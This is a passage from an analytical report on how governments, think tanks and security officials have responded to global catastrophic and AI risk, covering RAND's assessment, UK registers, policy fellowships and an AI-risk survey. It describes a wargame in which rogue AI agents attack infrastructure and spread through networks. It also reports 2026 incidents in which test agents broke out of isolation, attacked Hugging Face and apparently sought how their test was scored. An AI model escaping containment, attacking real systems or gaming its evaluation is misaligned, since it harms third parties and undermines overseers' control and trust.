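| Asteroids and comets | One 3 km object about every 10 million years | Steady or falling | Geological record and astronomy |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80 percent | Rising | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones |
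| Climate change | Less than 1 percent for warming above 4°C | Rising | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades |
| Pandemics | No single figure | Rising | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for accidents and engineered viruses |
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Apparently rising, by an unknown amount | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

Willis and colleagues concluded that global catastrophic risk had increased in recent years and would probably keep rising. Human activity drives the four rising hazards. The risk from the two natural hazards is steady, though the asteroid risk may be falling as detection improves.

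Official attention also follows risk only loosely. RAND's figures imply a 0.2 percent chance of a supereruption over the Act's 30-year period, nearly 700 times the 0.0003 percent chance of an impact by a 3 km object. But NASA has an office for asteroids and has already changed the orbit of one, whereas RAND found no credible way to prevent an eruption. The difference in attention may owe more to officials' preference for problems they can act on than to any calculation of danger.

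RAND's researchers did not organise the report around probabilities because they had too little evidence about several of the hazards and expected to have low confidence in any estimate, even one that pooled expert judgements. They also thought the hazards arise in such different ways that ranking them by a single number would be more misleading than useful. They instead described the steps by which each disaster could unfold, which shows planners where they might interrupt it.

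AI was the hardest risk to assess because no AI catastrophe has happened and the likelihood of one depends on how people decide to build and use the systems. The researchers expected AI to worsen other dangers, including nuclear war and pandemics, and thought it might destabilise governments or leave people without control over their own affairs. They would not say how large the risk was or how fast it was growing.

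This caution protects the report from Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of AI forecasts, that the numbers have no basis. RAND also kept confidence separate from likelihood and warned readers that low confidence in an outcome does not make it improbable. But Congress had asked for an estimate of the total risk, and RAND did not set itself the task of producing one. The description "deeply uncertain" is little help to an official who wants to know whether a programme is worth $20 billion.

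A literature review can also mislead when its subject carries a stigma. If people have avoided studying a topic to protect their careers, the review will find few studies and accurately report that the evidence is thin, but the gap will partly reflect the stigma. The researchers did recommend a federal research programme, which is the sensible remedy if it is funded.

The RAND report includes a table that lists a pause in AI development until safety protocols exist among the ways to reduce the likelihood of an AI disaster. Nineteen months earlier, an indefinite pause had come up at the White House as part of a joke. RAND listed this option without recommending it, but an official who mentions a pause can now cite a government-funded report.

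RAND also tried to make the work acceptable to people who reject longtermism. Its ethics chapter explains why a utilitarian might prioritize the trillions of people who could live in the future, then cites the political scientist Joseph Nye's objection that this amounts to a "dictatorship of future generations over the present one". The researchers looked for measures that several ethical views would support, such as making communities more resilient to both ordinary and extreme disasters. This answers Cremer and Kemp's complaint about the values behind the field's advice fairly well.

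### Registers that stop short of extinction

For each danger in Britain's National Risk Register, officials describe a "reasonable worst case", the worst version they consider plausible after discarding highly unlikely variations. This gives hospitals and local councils a definite scenario to prepare for. Discarding those variations also tends to exclude extinction, since nearly every route to extinction is a highly unlikely variation of something milder.

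The pandemic scenario in the 2023 edition involves up to 840,000 deaths in Britain, or a little over 1 percent of the population. The same death rate across the world would kill about 100 million people, which is ten times the lower threshold for a global catastrophe but an eighth of the higher one. A planner who prepared perfectly for this scenario would still not be ready for a virus designed to kill most people.

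The register's scoring also hides the difference between a very bad disaster and one that nobody survives. Its top band for deaths starts at just over 1,000, so a disaster that killed 2,000 people in Britain would get the same score for deaths as one that killed everybody. This is reasonable for deciding which emergencies need national coordination, but useless for comparing those two disasters.

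A House of Lords committee's December 2021 report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, criticised the government for looking only two years ahead, for needless secrecy, and for handling unlikely but severe dangers badly. The 2023 register assessed accidents and natural hazards over five years but kept the two-year period for malicious attacks. For a danger with a 1-in-1,000 chance of occurring each year, extending the period from two years to five raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.5 percent, which still looks negligible. The register treated AI as a slow-moving "chronic" risk, outside the main list of emergencies.

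The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction has published work that includes the worst outcomes. Willis and colleagues quote its definition of existential risk, which covers extinction and "the irreversible end of development". This definition is closer to Bostrom's idea than the American law is, but its wording suits an organisation with many poorer member states. A separate paper submitted to the office used the lower threshold for a global catastrophe. RAND pointed out that cancer reaches this threshold every year, with about 10 million deaths, and heart disease kills more than 20 million, so the threshold makes sense only for new or sudden events. The office can spread such definitions among governments but cannot make any government plan for the risks they describe.

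Polling in New Zealand has found public support for planning against global catastrophes, which should reassure ministers who fear ridicule from voters. The polling does not show that voters would accept higher taxes or a smaller hospital budget to pay for the plans.

### From a report to a plan

In the Act, Congress set a deadline for the assessment but not for the annex that is supposed to follow it. The exercise is due a year after the annex, and the final report a year after the exercise, so the department could delay all three indefinitely without missing a deadline.

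RAND's report, the first step, appeared ten months after Congress's deadline of 23 December 2023. RAND stated that its results did not necessarily reflect the department's opinion, but some readers treated the report as official policy work, and *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024) described it as the department's own publication. This arrangement lets an agency that is wary of the subject take credit for a report without having agreed with any of it.

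It is harder to establish what the department has done about the annex, because the final law dropped the duty to publish the strategy. In early 2025 FEMA described a set of annexes for particular emergencies, including power cuts, chemical spills, radiation and biological incidents. These would be useful in a catastrophe, but each covers one kind of emergency, while the Act requires a strategy for several systems failing together when neither the states nor the armed forces can help.

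RAND's report gives officials who are reluctant to plan for an AI catastrophe some reason to wait. It recommends that governments develop plans when an assessment rests on adequate evidence, and RAND found hardly any evidence on how likely such a catastrophe is. But the report also recommends adapting planning to uncertainties that nobody can resolve, which officials could cite as a reason to start. The Act does not settle whether they should wait.

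FEMA has also had more urgent problems than an annex with no deadline. It handled 84 presidentially declared emergencies and major disasters in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026). Its staff are also unlikely to give the annex priority while they do not know whether the agency will survive. President Trump has since suggested dissolving FEMA in its current form, and a council he set up to review it delivered its recommendations in May 2026. Bills in Congress would either raise the agency to cabinet rank or abolish it.

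The Act's other weakness is that it provides no money. In the cost estimate printed by the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, the Congressional Budget Office had not calculated what agencies would have to spend. NASA missed its 2020 deadline for the asteroid search by a wide margin, even though the search had a legal target and some money. A department can meet a duty to write a report by paying a contractor once. It would need a few permanent staff to keep working on the subject between reports, and the Act does not require it to hire any.

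The next assessment is not due until December 2033. A ten-year interval suits supervolcanoes, which will not have changed by then, but the evidence on AI that RAND gathered in 2024 will be badly out of date long before the law requires anyone to review it.

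## What have trusted messengers, think tanks and exercises achieved?

In 2022, while the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act was still a bill, two former members of Congress argued for it in Breaking Defense, a news site for people who work on military policy. Brad Carson, a Democrat, had been Under Secretary of the Army, and Mike Rogers, a Republican, had chaired the House Intelligence Committee. Both were trusted messengers, people whose standing with an audience makes a claim acceptable to it. Donors worried about catastrophic risk have also tried to build such standing by funding think tanks, crisis exercises and government staff.

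### An article for defence readers

In *Ignoring global catastrophic risk threatens American national security*, Carson and Rogers introduce themselves near the top as "former senior US national security officials". They begin with Covid-19 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which their readers had just lived through, before mentioning asteroids and supervolcanoes.

They rely on the intelligence agencies to describe the strangest dangers. Runaway AI appears only in a passage on existential risks that they quote from the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040*. (The passage calls these risks "anthropomorphic", presumably meaning man-made.) Readers who dismiss runaway AI as absurd therefore also have to dismiss the council's view.

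Carson and Rogers list agencies that already do part of the work. The health department has to prepare for pandemics worse than Covid-19, NASA tracks asteroids, the State Department works to control weapons of mass destruction, and the Pentagon is learning about the risks of new technologies. They complain that nobody has assessed all these dangers together. Officials who accept this only have to coordinate existing programmes, which is a familiar request in Washington.

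The argument best suited to defence readers concerns continuity of government, the planning that would keep a constitutional government working after a disaster. Carson and Rogers call this planning, which includes "doomsday bunkers", the "last line of defense", and argue that planners can't prepare the government to survive threats that nobody has studied. One of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees was afraid of looking like a doomsday prepper, but the American government has funded and staffed its own doomsday preparations for decades.

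Carson and Rogers never use the word "extinction" in the article, give no probabilities, and do not mention future generations or the researchers who study these dangers as a class. They still address the same subject, since they quote the bill's definition, which covered events that could "destroy" human civilisation.

Congress passed the Act that December, but without the word "destroy" or the requirement for a report on whether continuity plans were adequate. The final law therefore did little to address the reason Carson and Rogers had given defence readers for the bill. Nobody can tell whether they changed any votes, because the text passed inside the annual defence bill. Their article was perhaps most useful to congressional staff, who could hand it to a doubtful colleague.

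### Names on statements and book covers

Henry Kissinger, who was far better known than either of them, came to AI by accident. In *How the Enlightenment Ends*, a 2018 essay for The Atlantic, he recalls that he nearly skipped a conference session on AI three years earlier. He stayed because the speaker was describing a program that would soon challenge the world's best players of Go, a board game more complex than chess. He knew he lacked technical competence, so he organised informal discussions with people who had it, and came away more worried.

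He wondered whether human history might go the way of the Incas when they met the Spanish, but the three dangers he set out were less dramatic: AI might misunderstand its instructions, change how people think and what they value, or reach conclusions it couldn't explain. He thought misunderstanding was more likely than the science fiction story of machines turning on their creators. He wanted the government to consider a presidential commission of eminent thinkers. Congress created a commission on AI and national security that year, but it was a different kind from the one he described, and there is no sign that his essay led to it.

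Policymakers told Nathan and Hyams that figures such as Kissinger were influential. Kissinger's essay on AI probably made the subject respectable among diplomats, but they would have learned little about extinction from it. Such figures have their own opinions, and campaigners can't choose which ones they pass on.

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leading AI scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The signatories had technical standing, but some readers suspected the motives of the company heads because they were warning about their own products.

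A statement published in October 2025 had more support from security circles. In it, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. According to Fortune (2025), the signatories included the Trump ally Steve Bannon and Admiral Mike Mullen, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under Presidents Bush and Obama. Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser, also signed. The institute later counted almost 65,000 signatories, including seven former members of Congress.

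The institute weakened its case by overstating a poll. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's own announcement under a later date, quotes its president, Max Tegmark, as saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll found that 5 percent of Americans supported the existing, unregulated development of advanced AI. Some of the other 95 percent may have had no opinion, and only 64 percent of Americans wanted superintelligence held back until it was safe. An intelligence analyst would notice the difference and might then question the rest of the announcement.

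Signed open letters have had little visible effect on AI companies. According to The Decoder, the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause started a debate but did not slow the industry down.

Former officials also endorsed Yudkowsky and Soares's book, though not all of them endorsed its conclusion. Soares lists seven endorsements, six of them from people who had worked on national security. Jon Wolfsthal, a former National Security Council official, found the case for "global human annihilation" compelling. Suzanne Spaulding, a former under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, said only that the book raised a very serious issue that demanded attention.

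Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, disagreed with the book's title. He doubted that AI was on course to cause human extinction, but acknowledged that this might be "a failure of imagination on my part". He still thought it was time to take prudent steps against the worst outcomes, and that the book's proposals deserved serious consideration.

Shanahan's endorsement is probably the most useful for a cautious official, who can adopt his position without claiming to believe that everyone will die. His position follows the same reasoning as paying for a review of a warning that is probably wrong. The list can't show how security officials in general reacted to the book, because publishers print only favorable endorsements.

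Counting such names can also exaggerate the breadth of support. Wolfsthal endorsed the book, signed the October statement, and directs work on global risk at the Federation of American Scientists, which has run a project with the Future of Life Institute. He may be right each time, but an official who came across all three would have heard from only one person. Most of the others had left office too. A retired admiral doesn't risk a promotion by signing, so his signature is weak evidence of what serving officers think, although support from an outsider like him may be what allows them to speak.

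### New think tanks and old ones

An endorsement can get officials' attention, but they also need people who can answer their questions week after week. In 2019 Georgetown University set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) with $55 million over five years from Open Philanthropy. Georgetown presented it as the largest American centre on AI policy, named the donor, and promised nonpartisan analysis. Jason Matheny, the founding director, said that demand for analysis of AI policy had grown much faster than supply. The announcement mentioned risks and ethics but not extinction. On the donors' side, Good Ventures' *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* connected the grant to Open Philanthropy's interest in the future of AI.

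Matheny had run the research agency of the American intelligence community, which is what most officials would have known him for. He had also written about human extinction. Cremer and Kemp cite his low estimate that 10¹⁶ people could live in the future even if humanity never left Earth. He could speak to intelligence officials as a former colleague, so in his case the field did not need an outsider to present its work.

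CSET grew quickly. It reported that it had more than 50 full-time staff and had produced over 120 reports when Open Philanthropy gave it another $42 million, bringing its total funding for 2019 to 2025 to more than $100 million. Open Philanthropy's two grants total $97 million, so the centre, like much of the field, depended heavily on one donor. The number of reports is weak evidence of whether anyone acted on them.

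The Nuclear Threat Initiative had standing long before it worked on engineered pandemics. Its president, Joan Rohlfing, had overseen nuclear weapons programmes at the Defense Department and for a congressional committee. In 2018 the organisation began an initiative on biological risks. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum, Rohlfing (2021) described work with the World Economic Forum on a common way to screen synthetic DNA orders, and plans for an international organisation to spread such practices. The initiative can work directly with companies and scientists while governments decide whether to require such checks.

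Rohlfing also put the chance of a catastrophic nuclear event at about 0.5 percent a year, which would add up to about 22 percent over fifty years if it stayed constant. She called the figure a judgement, based on her career and on the record of accidents and false alarms. She added that the risk might be ten times higher at the time, because Russian forces were massing on Ukraine's border. Narayanan and Kapoor object to such estimates of AI risk, but Rohlfing's estimate has more evidence behind it than those do.

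The nuclear experts had standing but were short of money. Early in 2021 the MacArthur Foundation announced that it would stop funding nuclear work. By its own estimate, it had supplied around 45 percent of philanthropic money for civil society groups in the area. Rohlfing said many of her colleagues had begun to feel like "a dying tribe", and she welcomed effective altruists as "the new vanguard". Existential risk research, for its part, had rich donors and needed respectable partners. But a respected institution that takes these donors' money may become reluctant to criticise them.

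The Federation of American Scientists, founded in 1945 by scientists from the atomic bomb project, spent 18 months working with the Future of Life Institute on how AI affects nuclear, biological, cyber and military risks. It says the project included roundtables and a final report, followed by a gala for more than 200 people at the International Spy Museum. The organisers gave awards to five people, including Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal. The staff member who described the project had a real change of mind, but had also worked on it. They had previously thought of existential risk mainly in terms of nuclear weapons, and now thought much more about how AI could worsen several dangers at once.

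The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports on another meeting, whose participants included Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu and experts from RAND and the Carnegie Endowment. They broadly agreed that more capable and autonomous AI could threaten national security and global stability, despite uncertainty about timing and disputes over the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The participants had chosen to attend, but their agreement suggests that officials can discuss what to do without first agreeing on a definition or a date.

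### Two hours with a rogue AI

Officials in a tabletop exercise have to give advice in front of other people, whereas they can put a report aside after the first page. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency, which lasts two hours and needs no preparation. Ten to sixteen players take the roles of senior members of the National Security Council, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser.

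In the first turn, unknown attackers have hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people are dead in Los Angeles. The players discuss options and advise the president. In the second turn, set a week later, they learn that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents have spread through the world's computer networks and begun to take over factories, and nobody knows their goals. The players give new advice and look back at their earlier decisions.

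The right response depended almost entirely on who was to blame:

| Suspected attacker | What players wanted to do | China's part |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat it as an act of war and forestall moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Form a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Necessary partner |

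The United States could hardly mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation in the same week. A player who recommends confronting China and then learns that China was also a victim is more likely to remember this than someone who reads it in a paper. The players wanted faster ways to identify an attacker, backup systems for critical infrastructure, and a plan written in advance. They also identified steps that would help no matter who was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres.

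Exercises suit a subject that carries a stigma. The scenario includes a rogue AI, so no player has to raise the idea first or say she believes in it. Taking part, like writing a report required by law, reveals little about her opinions. Because the scenario assumes the danger, an exercise provides no evidence that it is likely. Smith and colleagues chose loss of control because the possible harm was so large, and acknowledged that it was unclear how it might happen.

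RAND ran Robot Insurgency four times, beginning in spring 2025, with 50 players in all. Only 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In one run, 11 of the 12 players were analysts, while in another, all 11 were current or former officials. Much of the exercises' output therefore came from people who already studied such problems for a living.

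The wider series included 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, according to Girven, a member of the RAND team. These totalled more than 1,400 player hours, or roughly 700 places at two hours each. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), a later report in the series, describes ten more exercises with 119 participants about an AI-generated virus that someone releases by accident. In Canada, the Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full-day exercise on AI security in 2025, according to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*. Co-hosting by a central government office is better evidence of acceptance than a large number of player hours.

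Rival states could also hold joint exercises. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop, suggests these would teach each side the other's emergency procedures and make misunderstandings less likely. In the third case in the table, the US and Chinese governments would need to know each other's procedures almost immediately.

It is harder to say whether exercises change anyone's mind. RAND designed its series to find out what information, capabilities and plans the players wanted, not to measure whether their opinions changed. Assessment of participants is rare. The 2024 review *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* found only three papers on how to do it. The closest measurements come from two other formats.

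*The As-If Machine* (2026) reports two experiments in which an AI system helped people imagine living through the consequences of a long-term risk. The risk felt closer to them than to people who had read an expert's description, by 0.36 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.38 in the other. If the responses followed a bell curve, the average person in the simulation felt closer to the risk than about 64 percent of the readers. The effect on attitudes was less dependable. The first experiment's scenario had a fixed wait of 14 months, which helped people picture the consequence but also gave them a specific claim to reject. RAND sets its scenarios 12 to 18 months ahead, so it may have the same problem with sceptical players.

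The other measurement comes from a talk and discussion at Harvard in March 2026 about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares 89 attendees' answers before and after it. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. None of the self-described experts raised their estimates, and 20 percent lowered theirs. The audience had chosen to come, and the survey could not show whether the change lasted. If exercises work in a similar way, they will most affect officials who are new to the subject.

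### Who pays for the staff?

Donors have also helped place people inside government, which has caused more controversy than the think tanks or exercises. The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains fellows, mostly with backgrounds in AI and biotechnology, and helps them find one- or two-year posts in Senate offices, congressional committees, federal departments and think tanks, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* A 1970 law allows non-profits to pay fellows' salaries, so an office can get an expert at no cost. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable assessment for donors, reports that everyone who had completed the fellowship had stayed in policy or public service.

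In October 2023 Politico published an investigation into this network. According to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, a Fortune newsletter that summarised the findings (Lazzaro, 2023), Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators working most closely with Chuck Schumer on AI legislation each had a fellow funded by Open Philanthropy, as did Senator Blumenthal, whose fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Critics feared that these fellows would draw Congress towards distant risks and away from rules that would restrict AI companies immediately.

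Lazzaro called the influence covert, though she acknowledged that the arrangement was legal and that other industries also pursue their interests in Washington. She noted that five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022.

The critics make two accusations. One is that the fellows serve the AI industry. In the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight said that the industry was putting its own staff into Congress and called this a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy had indeed been an early backer of OpenAI. But the Washington Examiner also reports that fellows worked on export controls for advanced chips, which can reduce American chipmakers' sales in China, so it is hard to see that work as a favour to the whole industry.

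The other accusation is that the fellows advance their donors' ideas about which dangers matter. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for ideology, and leaves each fellow's work to the host office. A person close to the institute told the Washington Examiner that the fellows held varied views and that some were sceptical of effective altruism. The newspaper noted that some fellows had published essays criticising the apocalyptic arguments.

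If true, these replies answer the charge that donors instruct the fellows. But a donor who pays for experts in AI and biotechnology, and not in housing or pensions, still affects what an office has time to think about. That is partly the purpose of the programme, since one reason officials neglect these risks is that they are short of staff. Outsiders also have difficulty tracing a fellow's influence. Senator Jim Banks hosted a fellow and then introduced a bill on chip exports in August 2025, and his office did not respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape it.

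Some officials attack the people who give the warnings more than they attack their funding. In August 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that "doomer" narratives about AI had been wrong. The label covers both someone like Shanahan, who doubts that AI will cause extinction but favours precautions, and someone who expects it to kill everybody. In Hardin's announcement, Wolfsthal objects to treating the debate as a struggle between "so called doomers and optimists".

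### Can borrowed credibility survive disclosure?

What each of these achieves depends largely on how much the audience has to take on trust. An endorsement offers only the endorser's judgement, so a hidden payment would destroy most of its value. A think tank's report also contains evidence that a sceptical reader can check. Exercises fall in between, because players can judge the discussion for themselves but did not choose the scenario.

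Smith and colleagues' report on Robot Insurgency names RAND's donors at the front, including Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures and Jaan Tallinn, and says that donors have no influence over findings. Readers cannot verify this, but they can look for conclusions that would please those donors. Matheny, who by then was running RAND, told an internal meeting in October 2023 that its analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action", according to the Washington Examiner. He had an interest in thinking so, and we cannot tell from his claim whether the officials who used the analyses knew or cared who had paid for them.

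CSET and the fellowships suggest that an organisation does better to name its donor before a journalist does. Georgetown University named CSET's donor when it announced the centre, so nobody could later expose the connection. The funding of the fellows became news when a reporter described it as a network. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* later made a similar complaint about journalists. But the comparison is not a fair test, because CSET's analysts publish their work while fellows can help write laws in private. Journalists would probably have taken more interest in the fellows however openly Horizon had named its donors.

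The publicity did not end the fellowships. The Washington Examiner's later article reported nine placements in Republican congressional offices, six in Democratic ones, and others at the Defense Department, the Commerce Department and the White House. These placements show that offices wanted the help, but not that they trusted the donor, since an overworked staff may accept a free expert despite some misgivings. Nobody seems to have given two groups of officials the same advice, told only one who had paid for it, and compared how the two groups used it.

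Congress could also pay for more of this expertise itself. It had its own technical advisers at the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced one of the nuclear casualty estimates that Cohn cited, until it closed the office in 1995 to save money.

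## Have security professionals changed their minds, and why?

In September 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, published *AI and the Future of National Security*, a survey of how national security professionals see advanced AI. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) knew of no earlier public data on these professionals' views. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who doubted that AI would cause human extinction but favoured precautions, co-wrote the foreword. By the end of that month, AI companies had disclosed that their systems had broken into other organisations' computers, and President Trump had called fears of an AI takeover a hoax.

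### A 33 percent chance of losing control

IST sent 350 invitations, and 111 people completed the survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87 percent were serving or had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. Nearly half of that group had worked for the Defense Department, and a third for the White House and its offices. The survey had more than 70 questions, and IST offered $150 to everyone who finished it.

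Respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33 percent. Estimates varied widely, with the middle half running from 15 to 75 percent. Only 13 percent of respondents put the chance below 10 percent.

IST misreported this result. Its press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), and its web summary, *AI and the Future of National Security*, both state that 33 percent of respondents expected AI to escape control within ten years. In fact, 33 percent was the median probability respondents gave, and someone who gives an event a 33 percent chance expects it not to happen. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the survey's lead author telling the launch event that respondents were "very confident" it would happen, which the median does not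 support either.

The press release also describes the event as AI operating beyond human control "with no way to regain it". The full report's account of the question doesn't include that condition, so the question might cover an AI agent that escapes from a test for a weekend before engineers shut it down. Some respondents may have had only a temporary loss of control like this in mind.

They gave much lower probabilities for catastrophe. The survey defined a catastrophe as more than 10 million deaths, the lower of the thresholds specialists have proposed for a global catastrophe. Twenty-six percent of respondents gave AI at least a 10 percent chance of causing one before 2050. A majority put the chance of AI causing human extinction within 50 years below 1 percent. Someone who gave the median answer on control and agreed with the majority on extinction would give humanity at least a 97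 percent chance of surviving if AI escaped control.

Respondents also ranked AI's threats to US national security. Seventy-two percent put misuse by adversaries, for example to make biological or cyber weapons, in their top three, and 51 percent included automated disinformation. Thirty-nine percent included humans gradually ceding agency to AI, and the same share included security flaws in AI systems. One would expect this order from people trained to look for an enemy first.

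IST's headline finding was that 61 percent of respondents put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the highest level they thought society should accept. Only 56 people gave usable answers to both questions, so the 61 percent is about 34 people, or 31 percent of everyone who took the survey. Nine of the 34 chose the same range for both answers, such as 1 to 5 percent, so their estimates could be above or below their limits. That leaves about 25 people who clearly thought the risk was too high. In the foreword, Shanahan and IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, say that "a majority of respondents" put the risk at or above their limit, but don't mention that only about half of respondents answered both questions.

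### What the survey leaves open

The survey can't show that anyone changed their mind, because IST had never run it before, and Tkeshelashvili calls the findings a baseline. Several respondents wrote that their own forecasts had shortened in recent months, which is some evidence of change. Nathan and Hyams's interviews from 2019 and 2020 can't serve as an earlier wave of the survey, because the interviewees were a different and much smaller group answering different questions.

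IST found respondents through its professional networks and then asked them to suggest others. More than 93 percent had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and over half gave technology or technology policy as their main expertise. Security professionals who don't work on AI, such as an officer who plans tank maintenance, might answer very differently. Of the 350 people invited, 111 completed the survey. If all 111 answered the question about control, roughly 97 of them put the chance at 10 percent or more. The share among all 350 would be 28 percent if everyone who did not complete the survey put the chance lower, and 96 percent if they all agreed with the 97. The true share is presumably somewhere between these extremes, but it can't be determined from the survey.

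The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, supported the project as IST's partner. IST says the authors alone are responsible for the analysis. Several of the results would disappoint the sponsor. Most respondents thought AI unlikely to cause extinction, misuse ranked above the loss of human agency, and a vocal minority rejected the concept of artificial general intelligence as a guide to policy. The sponsor's influence is more likely to show in which questions IST asked and which results it publicized.

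IST promised respondents confidentiality, so their answers may differ from what they say at work. IST notes in its press release that strong private support for mandatory regulation has not become "broad public calls for the same". This could be the silence that Granovetter's model predicts, in which colleagues share a worry and each waits for others to speak. But serving officials may also keep quiet because they are not free to contradict the administration, even if the subject is respectable. The private support is also weaker than IST suggests. Of the 42 people who answered the section on cybersecurity, 93 percent favoured some kind of standard, but only 26 percent chose mandatory federal rules for every sector.

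The survey is good evidence that some experienced security professionals take the danger of loss of control seriously. It is only indirect evidence about stigma, because the published results don't show whether respondents would raise the subject in a meeting or what they would think of a colleague who did.

### From the break-ins to Shenzhen

In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own. In early August the British government's AI Security Institute reported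 similar incidents, and more were reported involving Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

American legislators treated the Hugging Face attack as a normal subject for oversight. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, a House subcommittee on cybersecurity asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. Both could act without believing in extinction risk, because the agents had broken into a real company.

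The administration had been moving the other way since January, when the Pentagon's AI strategy stated that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the field's term for making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The Pentagon had evidently learned the term, but its strategy treated imperfect alignment as a risk that the armed forces should accept. In June a presidential memorandum told the Pentagon to rewrite its policy on autonomous weapons and to get the most advanced models to its staff faster.

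In September the heads of AI companies, led by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, called for slower development. Trump replied that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026). He also phoned Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference, and told him over the speaker that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax" (Financial Express, *'China has no guardrails'*). On 23 September Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman briefed the UN Security Council (Associated Press, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all...*, 2026).

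Within days Trump agreed to two safety measures. He and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and a regular dialogue, which was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, as the Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

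The official name of the dialogue is easy to misread because Trump's officials now use "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, while researchers use it to mean a system far more capable than people. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House as saying that the two leaders had agreed to use the term instead of "artificial intelligence". A count of how often American officials say the word would therefore show a huge rise in 2026, but very little of that rise would be evidence that they had accepted the researchers' concern.

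The Republicans lost both chambers of Congress in the November midterm elections, and Trump's tone softened within days. In an interview broadcast on 8 November, he told CBS, "I don't mind guardrails", but said he did not want rules that would leave the United States far behind China, according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. He did not name any specific safeguards. Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA* notes that Trump had signed an order in December 2025 telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

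Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that Xi urged the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control" (*Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, Rediff, 2026).

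Xi's phrase is closer to what extinction researchers worry about. A rule that a person must approve each military operation would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because no commander had ordered it. Bessent did not say how either country would check that the other was complying. In a speech at the same summit, Trump opposed any global regulation of superintelligence, though he admitted it had some bad elements (Interfax-Ukraine, *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*). Disputes over AI chips also continued (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The two leaders expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

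### Which explanation fits the dates?

People have credited the change in official attention to several causes, which predict different dates and different dangers.

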